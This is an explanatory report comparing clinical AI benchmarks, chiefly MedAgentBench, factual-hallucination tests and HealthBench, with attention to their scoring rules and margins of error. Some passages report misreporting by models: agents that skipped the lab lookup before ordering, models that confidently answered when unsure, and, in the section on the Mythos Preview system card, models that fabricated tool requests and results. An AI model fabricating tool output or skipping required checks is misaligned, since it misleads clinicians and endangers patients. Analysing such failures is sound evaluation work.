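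Each task has an instruction, worded as a clinician might put it, and the kind of context a hospital's IT staff would supply. The context gives the current date and time, the codes for the relevant tests and drugs, and any dosing rule. An agent therefore needs little medical knowledge, but it must follow instructions exactly and use the record system correctly.

In the original setup, the agent has nine functions. Six search the record, and the other three record vital signs, order medications, and order tests or procedures. In each round, the agent sends a search, submits an entry or order, or gives its final answer. It has at most eight rounds per task. It gets only one attempt at each task because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, a single wrong action can have serious consequences in medicine.

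### The potassium task, step by step

One of the ten categories deals with low potassium, which can disturb the heartbeat. The agent must check a patient's most recent potassium level and, if it is below 3.5 milliequivalents per liter (mEq/L), order 10 mEq of oral potassium for every 0.1 mEq/L below that threshold. *MedAgentBench v2*, a paper by Chen, Postelnik and colleagues on a better agent for the same test, reproduces the full instruction, which also tells the agent to pair this order with a blood test at 8 the next morning.

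Suppose the latest result is 3.2. In the first round, the agent searches for the patient's potassium results, using the record number and the code for the test. The server may return many results, and the agent has to find the most recent one. It then works out the dose:

(3.5 − 3.2) / 0.1 × 10 mEq = 30 mEq

In the second round, the agent submits a medication order for 30 mEq, with the patient's record number, the drug code from the context and the oral route. It orders the blood test in the third round and finishes in the fourth, leaving four rounds unused.

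If the latest result is 4.1, the agent should order nothing, which is by far the more common case. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) reports that only three of the 300 tasks require a medication order. Two categories of task involve replacement drugs, one for potassium and one for magnesium, so the agent should order no medication in 57 of their 60 tasks.

Jiang and colleagues describe half of the 300 tasks as requiring a change to the record, but with those 57 removed, at most 93 do. The benchmark does test whether an agent can refrain from an unnecessary order, which is a useful skill, but it hardly tests dosing. A model that got every dose wrong would lose only one percentage point, so the 92.3% is almost no evidence about whether Opus 4.5 can order the right amount of a drug.

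Ghafouri wrote 15 more potassium and magnesium tasks to fill this gap. The two open models in that study rarely handled medication orders well enough to produce correct examples, so Ghafouri had to script 32 of the 34 needed. This is weak evidence about Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, but it suggests that the benchmark has very few tasks of the hardest kind.

### What the grader checks

For tasks that ask for information, a program compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. The comparison is strict about format. If the reference answer is the number 5.4, a sentence that correctly gives the value as 5.4% counts as a failure.

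For tasks that involve an order, the program checks the order's content against a set of rules. The rules for the orthopedic referral, for example, require the right patient, the right procedure code, an urgent priority and a note with the clinical details. An agent that marks the referral as routine fails the task.

The order itself never reaches the record. The server takes about 90 seconds to start, and Jiang and colleagues did not want to reset it after every task, so they send it only the agent's searches. When the agent submits an order, the test software checks that the text is valid JSON, a common data format, and replies that the order succeeded. (*ClinEnv* (2026), a later benchmark, describes MedAgentBench as scoring the state of the database after the agent has acted, which is incorrect.)

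In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) confirmed that agents' orders are not saved on the server. Their agents submitted 189 orders for tests and referrals, and the server had none of them afterward. They also sent one order directly to two addresses on the server. The server created the order at the correct address and rejected it at the other, but an agent in the benchmark gets a success message either way.

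An agent therefore can't learn from a rejection and correct its mistake, as it could in a real system. It also can't confirm that it placed an order, because a search of the record will find nothing, and it might reasonably place the order again. For the same reason, MedAgentBench can't test how an agent handles the results of its own actions, such as a duplicate order or a warning about a drug interaction.

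The grader is good at finding mistakes in what the agent submits. Ghafouri tested this by taking correct runs and adding one error to each, such as the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or a missing order. The grader caught 378 of the 416 faulty runs, or 91%. In all 38 that it missed, the agent placed the right order without first looking up the lab result that justified it. The grader checks only orders and answers, so it could not detect the missing step.

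In practice this seems to inflate scores only slightly. Among 587 unmodified runs that the grader accepted, Ghafouri found nine (1.5%) in which the agent rightly ordered nothing but had never checked the lab result. That share could differ for other models. Skipping the check matters more for safety, because an agent that does so will eventually be given the case of a patient whose potassium really is low. A simple rule-based program that reviewed the agent's steps caught all 38 skipped checks, so this weakness would be easy to fix.

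A single attempt at each task also doesn't show whether a model would place the same orders again. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 50 of the tasks five times each with two small open models. With Llama-3.1-8B at a fairly random setting, the orders differed between runs in all 43 tasks where the model ordered anything. In 22 of those, all five runs got the same grade, nearly always a fail. The study found no task that a model passed five times while ordering materially different things, so it shows that weak models fail in varied ways. It didn't test whether a model like Opus 4.5 would place the same correct order five times in a row.

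### From 69.67% to 92.3%

Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 had the best result in January 2025, completing 69.67% of all tasks. It completed 85.33% of the tasks that asked only for information and 54.00% of those that could involve an order. GPT-4o came second with 64.00% overall.

Many of the failures were formatting errors rather than medical ones. The original setup required the model to write each request as plain text in an exact format and nothing else. Gemini 2.0 Flash broke this rule in 54% of its runs, usually by wrapping the request in a code block, and scored 38.33%. Other models found the right value but put it in a sentence.

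Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 had little trouble with the format and completed every one-step task. Its score fell to 81.67% on tasks with two steps and 23.33% on tasks with three or more. Llama 3.3, a weaker model overall, scored 46.67% on that last group, possibly because in some of those tasks the right decision is to order nothing, and a model that is too quick to act will fail them.

Opus 4.5's score of 92.3% corresponds to 277 of the 300 tasks, 68 more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 completed. The margin of error would be about 3 percentage points if the tasks were independent, but they come from only ten templates, and a model that misreads one template can fail most of the 30 tasks based on it. The roughly 23 tasks Opus 4.5 missed may be spread across all the templates or concentrated in one.

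The correction for related questions used for MedCalc-Bench gives a rough estimate of the effect. With 30 tasks per template and the same modest correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8 times as large, so the margin of error grows from 3 points to about 8. The correlation is only an assumption, but a wide margin is appropriate for predicting how the model would do on other kinds of record work.

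### What MedAgentBench v2 changed

Chen, Postelnik and colleagues, three of whom had co-authored the original benchmark, kept the 300 tasks but rebuilt the agent. They used GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, seven months before Opus 4.5. It completed 91.0% of the tasks with the new scaffold, and 98.0% when they also added a memory. The work became public on 15 November 2025 in a poster by Chen, Postelnik and Black (2025), about two months before Anthropic's launch.

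The new prompt told the model to restate each instruction, write a step-by-step plan, and act only when every condition for an action was met. It also included a few examples of correctly and incorrectly formatted answers. One guideline was that in an instruction of the form "if X, do Y, and also do Z", both Y and Z normally depend on X. The potassium task has this structure, and models tended to order the next morning's blood test even when the patient's potassium was normal. Chen, Postelnik and colleagues concede that a human might also misunderstand the instruction to "pair this order" with a test.

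The new tools removed most opportunities for formatting errors. The model filled in the fields of a separate tool for each kind of search or order instead of writing raw web requests. A calculator handled averages, doses and time differences, which greatly improved results in the category of tasks that require an average. A final tool made sure the answer had the right data type, so that a number did not arrive as text.

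The memory was a list of short lessons in the prompt. The researchers took up to five failed tasks from each category and gave a language model the instruction, the agent's response and the grading program's output for each one. The model wrote a correction of one to three sentences for each failure, and the agent had all of these lessons available on every later task.

One lesson came from the category on HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over several months. Under the instruction, the agent should order a new test if the last result is more than a year old, but the instruction does not cover patients who have never had one. The agent ordered a test for these patients in some runs but not in others. The lesson was to treat a missing result as an old one, as the grader does, and the agent then completed every task in the category.

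It also completed every potassium task. Chen, Postelnik and colleagues report that the mistake with the follow-up blood test disappeared once they added the HbA1c lesson, although that lesson doesn't mention potassium. They suggest that the agent picked up the style of the instructions. Their explanation is plausible because both tasks depend on recognizing when a condition applies, but the researchers describe only one such case.

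The 98.0% is less impressive than it looks, because the lessons contain information from the grader, including its answers to questions that the instructions leave open. The researchers set aside the tasks that had produced lessons and meant to test the agent on the rest, but the reported figures appear to include all 300. For example, the 96.67% reported for the four hardest categories matches 116 out of 120, and those categories contain 120 tasks in total. The 91.0% is more reliable, though the researchers had also designed the prompt and tools after studying failures on the same benchmark. Some of the remaining failures may not have been the agent's fault, because its searches returned at most 200 results while the grader could use up to 5,000.

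A hospital could legitimately use the same method. Staff would correct the agent when it misunderstood a local convention, and the agent would keep the correction. But a score obtained this way measures what an agent can do after training on the job, so it is not comparable with the score of a model attempting the tasks for the first time.

### How much of the gain is due to the model

GPT-4.1 without memory completed only about four tasks fewer than Opus 4.5, and with memory it completed 17 more. An older model in a good scaffold can therefore match a newer one on this benchmark. Anthropic disclosed little about its own scaffold beyond native tool use and a large thinking budget. The 22.6-point difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 and Opus 4.5 reflects a better model, an easier way to send requests, a larger thinking budget and possibly a better prompt.

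A scaffold alone can produce a gain of that size. In *Empowering Locally Deployable Medical Agent via State Enhanced Logical Skills*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three open models a memory of general rules drawn from earlier runs, without changing the models. The score of one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rose from 48.66% to 71.33%. But with A-Mem, a different memory system, the three models' average score fell from 41.22% to 30.44%. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the raw records of past tasks that A-Mem retrieved, which were often irrelevant to the new task.

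In the same study, the model with the lowest initial score gained 27 points from the better memory, while the one with the highest gained only 9. If that pattern holds for stronger models, Opus 4.5 would have benefited less from an elaborate scaffold than these models did. The evidence is limited, however, because it comes from only three models, all much weaker than Opus 4.5.

*Cura 1T* provides better evidence. In it, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), of the company Actava AI, used a fairly plain scaffold with three tools, for searching, submitting an order and finishing, and the usual limit of eight rounds. They describe no memory for the agent. They report 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 91.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.4% for GPT-5.5, apparently with this scaffold.

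| Source | Model | Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Original | 69.67% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | No memory | 48.66% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Memory of general rules | 71.33% |
| Chen, Postelnik and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | New prompt and tools | 91.0% |
| Chen, Postelnik and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | New prompt and tools, with memory | 98.0% |
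| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Native tool use, few other details | 92.3% |
| Chen, Qi and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | Three native tools | 93.7% |

If recent models reach about 90% with three simple tools, Opus 4.5 probably did not need a specially tuned prompt or memory to reach 92.3%. Much of its 22.6-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 then probably comes from improvements in the model itself, particularly in following instructions with several conditions, where the older model did worst. Native tool use must account for some of the rest. Measuring how much each contributed would require running both models in the same scaffold.

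Given the comparison with GPT-4.1, a hospital that already has a capable model may gain more from better tools and clearer instructions than from switching to a newer model. A hospital that connects Opus 4.5 to its records through a poor scaffold could also get much worse results than Anthropic did.

### New tasks and signs of saturation

Chen, Postelnik and colleagues created 300 new tasks to find out whether their agent had merely adapted to the original ones. They gave OpenAI's o3 model the full records of two patients and asked it to propose tasks. A physician rated the proposals and chose the ten most relevant, and the researchers made 30 versions of each. The person who ran the agent had not seen the new tasks before and did not adjust the agent for them.

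The new tasks generally involve more steps than the old ones. In one, the agent has to check whether a patient with active opioid orders also has a prescription for naloxone, which reverses an overdose, and order it if not. In another, the agent has to use a protocol for thyroid disease to decide from two blood tests whether to start a drug, repeat the tests or do nothing.

The agent completed 266 of the 300 tasks, or 88.67%. The difference from the 91.0% it achieved on the original tasks without memory is well within the margin of error, so the improvements to the prompt and tools seem to carry over to unfamiliar tasks. The researchers do not make clear whether the agent had its memory for this test. If it did, the drop from 98.0% suggests that many of the lessons helped only with the tasks they came from.

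Some of the failures on the new tasks would matter in a hospital. The agent had to find duplicate orders for heparin, a blood thinner, and stop the older one, but it failed to resubmit that order with a status of "canceled", as the task required. In another task, where it had to stop drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, it canceled one order for ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug, but missed a second order that named the drug only in free text. Other failures were harmless. When a patient had no heart-rate data, the agent answered with a single −1 to show that the data was missing, but the grader required two.

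On the original tasks, leading models have little room left to improve. Opus 4.8 scored 93.7%, completing about four more tasks than Opus 4.5 despite several rounds of model development in between. Its lead over GPT-5.5 is 4.3 points, with a margin of error of about 4.4 points even if all the tasks are independent. The benchmark can still distinguish strong models from weak ones, but it can't reliably rank the strong ones. Their scores differ much more on longer tests such as PhysicianBench.

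Developers can also train a model on the kinds of task it still fails. Chen, Qi and colleagues studied where the open model Kimi-K2.6 failed on MedAgentBench and generated new training examples of the same kinds of request. They kept the benchmark's own tasks out of the training data. The model's score rose from 84.7% to 96.7%, and to 97.3% after they fixed a bug in their test setup. In one example, the original model ordered the orthopedic referral with the right code but marked it routine, and the trained model marked it urgent. Such training makes a model better at this kind of order, but a few more points gained this way are weak evidence of its ability to do other work in a health record.

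There is no useful human score to compare with these results. In *MedAgentGym* (2025), a person attempted six of the tasks by writing code and solved them all, taking about 15 minutes each on average. Someone with a true success rate of 61% would solve six out of six about one time in 20. The time is more informative. In a sample of tasks run by Chen, Postelnik and colleagues, the GPT-4.1 agent took 8 to 21 seconds and cost one to seven cents per task. A clinician who knows the record system would surely need less than 15 minutes to look up a potassium level, so the real time saving depends on how long someone takes to check the agent's work.

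## The claim of fewer factual errors

Anthropic's claim about honesty concerns hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model produces as if they were fact. In a hospital, a hallucination might be an invented lab result or a nonexistent drug interaction. Kauderer-Abrams told Fierce Healthcare that healthcare leaves "basically no room for error" and that Anthropic had done a lot of work on the problem.

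Anthropic bases the claim on pages 48 and 49 of the Opus 4.5 system card, which cover three tests of factual knowledge. Anthropic reports more correct answers there, but the share of wrong answers stayed about the same on two of the tests and tended to rise on the third.

### Three tests of obscure facts

One of the tests, 100Q-Hard, is an internal Anthropic set of niche questions written by people. Another, SimpleQA Verified, has 1,000 questions, more than 70% of them about politics, science and technology, art, sports and geography, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*. Google built it by cleaning up an older OpenAI test that had some wrong reference answers (*SimpleQA Verified*, 2025). The third, AA-Omniscience, comes from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences,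 and the sciences and mathematics.

The models had to answer without searching the web. Another Claude model then graded each answer as correct, incorrect or unsure. Extended thinking had a limit of 16,000 tokens, a quarter of the limit in the launch chart.

With thinking on, Opus 4.5 had the highest share of correct answers of any Claude model on all three tests, leading by 11 percentage points on SimpleQA Verified. Thinking raised its share on AA-Omniscience by about 8 points. Without thinking, it did only about as well on these two tests as its predecessor, Opus 4.1, did with thinking.

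Because every answer is counted as correct, incorrect or unsure, a model that gives more correct answers and no fewer wrong ones must be admitting less often that it doesn't know. Anthropic observed this on SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience, where thinking made Opus 4.5 less likely to say it was unsure. In *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, Zvi Mowshowitz subtracted the wrong answers from the correct ones and got +8 points on SimpleQA Verified, by far the best result among the Claude models, and +16 on AA-Omniscience. He still thought the model was much too willing to answer when it didn't know. Anthropic concluded that the model was "still far from removing factual hallucinations in the absence of external tools".

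### Guessing and abstaining

Suppose two models each face 100 questions and answer 40 correctly. The first guesses on the other 60 and gets them all wrong. The second gets 10 wrong and declines to answer the other 50. A test that counts only correct answers gives both models 40%. But when a doctor gets an answer from the first model, it has a 40% chance of being right, compared with 80% (40 out of 50) for the second.

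Counting only wrong answers would be misleading too, because a model that refused every question would score perfectly despite being useless. Test results therefore need to list correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

The net score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, which is −20 for the first model and +30 for the second. Anthropic made it a primary measure in the system card for the next Opus model, Opus 4.6, because it rewards a model for abstaining instead of guessing. When Anthropic used a setting that encouraged Opus 4.6 to reason for longer, the model gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score fell.

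The net score assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good. If a wrong answer costs k points and a refusal costs nothing, a model with a probability p of being right can expect p − k(1 − p) points from answering. That is above zero only if

p > k / (1 + k)

With k = 1, as in the net score, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong dose is nine times as bad as a correct one is good, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

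How often a model abstains also depends on the prompt. When Epoch AI asked the SimpleQA Verified questions with no further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Epoch then added a line telling the models to treat the test as a guessing game with no penalty for errors, and the average refusal rate across the models it retested fell from 15% to under 1%. A hospital's own instructions could presumably also make Claude abstain more or less often.

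### Opus 4.5 on AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis ran AA-Omniscience on Opus 4.5 itself, which provides an outside check. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the method. An agent based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and each has one short, exact answer. One asks how many arteries cross the pelvic brim into the lesser pelvis in adult men. The prompt tells the model that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer. A grader model then sorts the answers into correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted. The main measure is a net score:

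Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The score runs from −100 to 100. Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, which is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), the model had an index of 10 with extended thinking, second to Gemini 3 Pro's 13. It answered 43% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 58%, so it gave a wrong answer to about a third of all the questions (58% of the remaining 57%). The table shows the same calculation for Opus 4.1 and for Claude Fable 5.1, a much newer model. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard lists Fable 5.1 with an index of 43, one point behind the leader, GPT-6 Astra.

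| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or not attempted | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 33% | 24% | 10 | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% |

These results agree with Anthropic's. Opus 4.5's share of correct answers was 7 points higher than Opus 4.1's, and with 6,000 questions the margin of error on each share is about 1 point. The 2-point rise in wrong answers could be mostly rounding and chance. If the rise is real, Opus 4.1 would be the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about three and a half times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

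The index of 10 is lower than the +16 Mowshowitz took from Anthropic's own run of the test. Anthropic used a different grader model. It may also have used only the 600 questions that Artificial Analysis has made public. If so, the margin of error on the net score would be about 7 points.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread. It rose from 49% to 58% between the two Opus models, although the share of wrong answers barely changed, because the rate is calculated only over questions the model did not answer correctly, and there were fewer of these. Fable 5.1 has the highest hallucination rate in the table and the fewest wrong answers. The share of wrong answers is more useful for judging how often a model will mislead someone.

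These shares are not error rates for everyday questions, because Jackson and colleagues aimed for questions that only an expert could answer and tested them on models from many companies to make sure they were hard enough.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that a later model, Claude Opus 5, scored 7 points higher on AA-Omniscience than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain. Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

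### Do general questions predict errors in medicine?

Overall scores seem to be a weak guide to reliability on health questions, especially for choosing between models. When Jackson and colleagues published their test, Opus 4.1 had the best overall index, but Grok 4 was the most reliable on the health questions.

Results on real cases can differ even more. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) gives hallucination scores for several models in eight medical specialties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than Gemini 3 Pro in all eight, although Sonnet had the lower hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. The gap was clear only in radiology, where Sonnet scored 0.142 and Gemini 0.098. The two were practically equal in kidney medicine.

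One reason for the mismatch is that a model working in a hospital mostly handles documents it has been given, such as a patient's record or an insurer's policy. Using those documents is a different ability from recalling facts from memory. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi et al., 2025), a Google benchmark suite, measures the two abilities separately. On 2,104 questions that models had to answer from memory, Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% and Opus 4.1 scored 33.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Google apparently ran Opus 4.5 without extended thinking, which would explain why it did not improve on Opus 4.1.

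Opus 4.5 scored 62.1% on the test of whether long answers stick to the documents provided, while Opus 4.1 scored 54.8%, a gap well outside the margin of error. For a hospital, this is better evidence of progress than the tests in Anthropic's footnote. Even so, nearly four in ten of Opus 4.5's answers failed the test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher, at 74.2%.

The length of the answers matters too. OpenAI limited the original SimpleQA to short questions because these are easy to grade. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) leaves open whether a model that does better on short answers also makes fewer errors in long ones. A discharge summary or an appeal letter contains dozens of claims, and the model can't simply decline to write it.

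A more worrying result for agents appears in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave the models 500 prompts that asked for something they had no tool to do, such as querying a database. Opus 4.5 avoided making things up in only 35.1% of cases, compared with 26.0% for Opus 4.6 and 84.8% for Mythos Preview. The earlier models often wrote out a fake request and a fake result. MedAgentBench always gives the agent a working search function, so a high score there doesn't show what Opus 4.5 would do if a hospital's connection to its records failed.

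Opus 4.5 also did better than every earlier Claude model on the system card's test of false premises. Anthropic asked about made-up concepts once directly ("Did this person develop this theory?") and once in a question that took the concept for granted. It counted a model as dishonest only if the model rejected the concept when asked directly but accepted it in the other question. A model that accepted the concept both times passed because its answers were consistent, even though it too would mislead a doctor who asked about a treatment that doesn't exist.

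### Invented statements in medical answers and notes

Studies of medical text find much lower error rates than the tests of obscure facts, but they count different things. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from clinical notes written by language models in 18 setups. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that 1.47% of the sentences contained a hallucination, and that 44% of the hallucinations could have affected the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

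A hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence adds up over a whole note. If errors are independent, a note of 20 sentences has about a one in four chance of containing at least one hallucination (1 − 0.9853^20), and about a one in eight chance of containing a serious one. The study also found an omission rate of 3.45%, more than twice the hallucination rate, and a test of factual questions would not detect omissions.

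*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* studied a system that gives advice on clinicians' notes in African primary care. Evaluators found fabricated or clinically inaccurate content in 50 of 1,469 responses, or 3.4%. In 14 of the 50, the model had misidentified a drug or misread an abbreviation. For example, it took "FGC" to mean female genital circumcision when the clinician meant "fair general condition". In another eight, it misjudged a measurement, such as by flagging an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal even though the patient was in Nairobi, about 1,800 meters above sea level. These errors come from not knowing local shorthand and circumstances, which general-knowledge questions are unlikely to test.

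Few such studies include Claude models, and some of those are dated. In *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, reviewers rated treatment advice for 50 cancer scenarios without knowing which system wrote each answer. They found fabricated or unsupported content in 10.0% of answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and 3.3% of answers from OpenAI's o1-preview. With only 50 scenarios, the difference is uncertain.

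*RxScribe Bench* (2026), a much newer comparison, tested how models read Indian outpatient prescriptions. Claude Opus 5 made up an average of 3.69 details per run, compared with 3.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.95 for GPT-5.6. But its high overall figure came largely from non-clinical details. It made up 549 details about the medicines in total, fewer than GPT-5.6's 600 and slightly more than Gemini's 530. Most of the errors about medicines were wrong generic names, which the prescriptions did not give and the models had to infer, so the main problem here, unlike in Nairobi, was a lack of knowledge.

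*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) objects to overall hallucination rates because they count a made-up citation and a made-up treatment protocol equally, even though a clinician who acted on them would do very different things. Allaf and Ozcan tested five models on 100 orthodontic questions and sorted the errors by severity. Forty-five of the questions named something that does not exist, so any detailed answer had to be invented.

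There is still no reliable overall hallucination rate for medicine. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* reviewed 21 sources, of which only five had tested models or ways to reduce their errors. The review did not combine the results because the studies differed too much in their models, settings and definitions of a hallucination.

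## OpenAI's physician-graded tests and how they differ

Every test that Anthropic cited at its launch has short answers or standard orders, which a program or another model can compare with a reference. Many medical questions have no single correct answer of that kind, and two doctors may write quite different good replies to the same worried patient. OpenAI launched its own healthcare products on 8 January 2026, three days before Anthropic, and cited HealthBench, a test designed for such replies that had been public since May 2025. Physicians wrote its grading criteria, and a language model applies them.

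### How HealthBench scores a reply

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations in which a member of the public or a clinician asks an AI model about health. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI produced them partly by synthetic generation and partly by having people probe models for weaknesses, and selected them for difficulty. OpenAI says the model's task is to give "the best possible response to the user's last message".

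OpenAI built the test with 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries. Each conversation has its own rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth points. There are 48,562 criteria in total, or about ten per conversation. Positive points reward something a good reply should contain, and negative points penalize something harmful or unhelpful. As HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains, a grader model, GPT-4.1, then decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is

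score = points earned / total positive points available

Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether he can take ibuprofen for back pain. An invented rubric for his question might have three criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen because it raises the risk of bleeding | +7 |
| Asks whether he has other symptoms | +3 |
| Suggests another anti-inflammatory drug, such as naproxen | −5 |

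The positive points add up to 10. A reply that advises against ibuprofen and suggests paracetamol instead, but asks nothing, scores 7/10, or 0.70. If it also mentions naproxen as an option, it scores (7 − 5)/10, or 0.20. A reply that only recommends naproxen scores −0.50.

According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a UK government version of the test, single replies can score below zero and only the final average has a floor of zero. A harmful reply can therefore cancel out a good one. Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, scores another rubric test with a formula modeled on HealthBench's, but raises each negative score to zero before averaging. Scores of 0.70 and −0.50 average 0.10 under the first rule and 0.35 under the second.

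About 39% of the physicians' criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy, and 16% awareness of context, such as asking for missing information. The rest cover communication and following instructions. Only 477 of the 5,000 conversations involve clinical documentation or structured health data, the kind of work Anthropic emphasized at its launch.

Physicians who wrote replies themselves, without AI, scored 0.13. The low score probably reflects the format more than their medical skill, because doctors don't normally write long chat replies and a short reply misses many of the completeness criteria. Physicians who could use replies from OpenAI's April 2025 models scored 0.48, about the same as the models alone (0.49).

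### The Consensus and Hard subsets

HealthBench Consensus contains 3,671 of the conversations and grades them only on 34 important behaviors, using criteria that at least two physicians validated. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 conversations that models found difficult. The choice between them changes the score enormously, as OpenAI shows in charts of its own models:

| Model | Full HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
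|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| GPT-5 main | 54.3 | 25.5 | 94.3 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |

GPT-4o looks useless on Hard and excellent on Consensus. Its score of exactly 0.0 on Hard also fits the scoring rule that Inspect Evals describes. If each negative reply counted as zero, GPT-4o could have scored 0.0 only by earning nothing on all 1,000 conversations. If only a negative average is raised to zero, its penalties just had to cancel out its points overall.

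Scores on Consensus cluster near the top of the scale, and GPT-5 main scores higher than o3 on it but lower on the other two. Readers can learn very little from "a HealthBench score" if the company reporting it doesn't name the subset.

### What OpenAI cited in January 2026

OpenAI (2026) launched ChatGPT for Healthcare, a workspace for hospital staff, and offered its models to developers of health software. The products ran on GPT-5.2. As evidence for these products, OpenAI cited HealthBench, GDPval (a test of professional work), and a study of an AI assistant in primary care at Penda Health.

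On HealthBench, OpenAI claimed only that GPT-5.2 scored higher than other models on "a subset of challenging health professional workflows from HealthBench Consensus". OpenAI had selected again from the Consensus conversations, but its text doesn't include the number it kept or the selection method. It correctly warned that the scores "should not be interpreted as percentage accuracy". A rubric score of 80 doesn't mean that 80% of the replies were right. Every reply might have earned most of its points but missed something, or a fifth of the replies might have been worthless.

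Pennic (2026) reports in *The GPT-5 Era* that GPT-5.2 beat models including Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Neither Pennic nor OpenAI's text gives scores, and no other coverage of the launch seems to report one for Opus 4.5, so the size of the lead is unknown.

The closest substitute is a run that Inspect Evals published in December 2025, which used 250 conversations from the full test and GPT-4o mini as the grader. GPT-5.1 scored 0.502, Gemini 3 Pro 0.443 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.415. GPT-5.1's 8.7-point lead over Sonnet 4.5 is larger than its margin of error of about 5 points. So OpenAI's models probably led Claude on HealthBench at the time, though the run tested Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.1, the predecessor of GPT-5.2.

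GDPval instead compares a model's work with a professional's on well-specified tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* reports that the model won or tied 70.9% of these comparisons across all 44 occupations. For healthcare, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 beat the human baseline in every role measured, but its text gave no figures. A hospital can conclude that the model does well on clearly described desk work, but much of the difficulty in a real job is working out what the task is.

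Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI published a comparison of its model with competitors' models. But OpenAI also built the test, chose the subset and ran the models, while Anthropic used medical tests that other people had built.

### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a test of 525 conversations between clinicians and a model. They cover consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. About a third come from red teaming, in which doctors deliberately tried to make models fail, and OpenAI included the hardest conversations 3.5 times as often as their natural share. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the results:

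| Who or what wrote the replies | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |

The physicians, who had unlimited time and web access, scored 43.7, while physicians scored 13 on the original HealthBench. The difference shows how much a human baseline depends on the questions, the criteria and the time allowed.

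ChatGPT for Clinicians leads Claude by 12 points, but the comparison is between a finished product and a bare model. The product adds a search function that draws on millions of medical sources, and OpenAI's model scored 10.9 points lower outside the product. The Decoder notes that it's unclear how much of the product's gain comes from the clinical setup and how much from the way OpenAI built the benchmark. Testing a whole product is reasonable, and Gumus quotes a 2026 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration that proposes testing devices as deployed. But a fair comparison would then test Claude inside Anthropic's healthcare tools.

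The bare GPT-5.4 model scores only 1.1 points higher than the bare Opus 4.7 model. Inspect Evals reports a standard error of 0.019 for 250 conversations, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.30 between conversations (0.019 × √250). With the same variation across 525 conversations, each model's score would have a margin of error of about 2.6 points. The true margin is probably wider, because HealthBench Professional has only about two criteria per conversation, so one grading decision can change a conversation's score a lot. The two models are effectively tied, and both score close to GPT-5.2, the model behind OpenAI's January launch.

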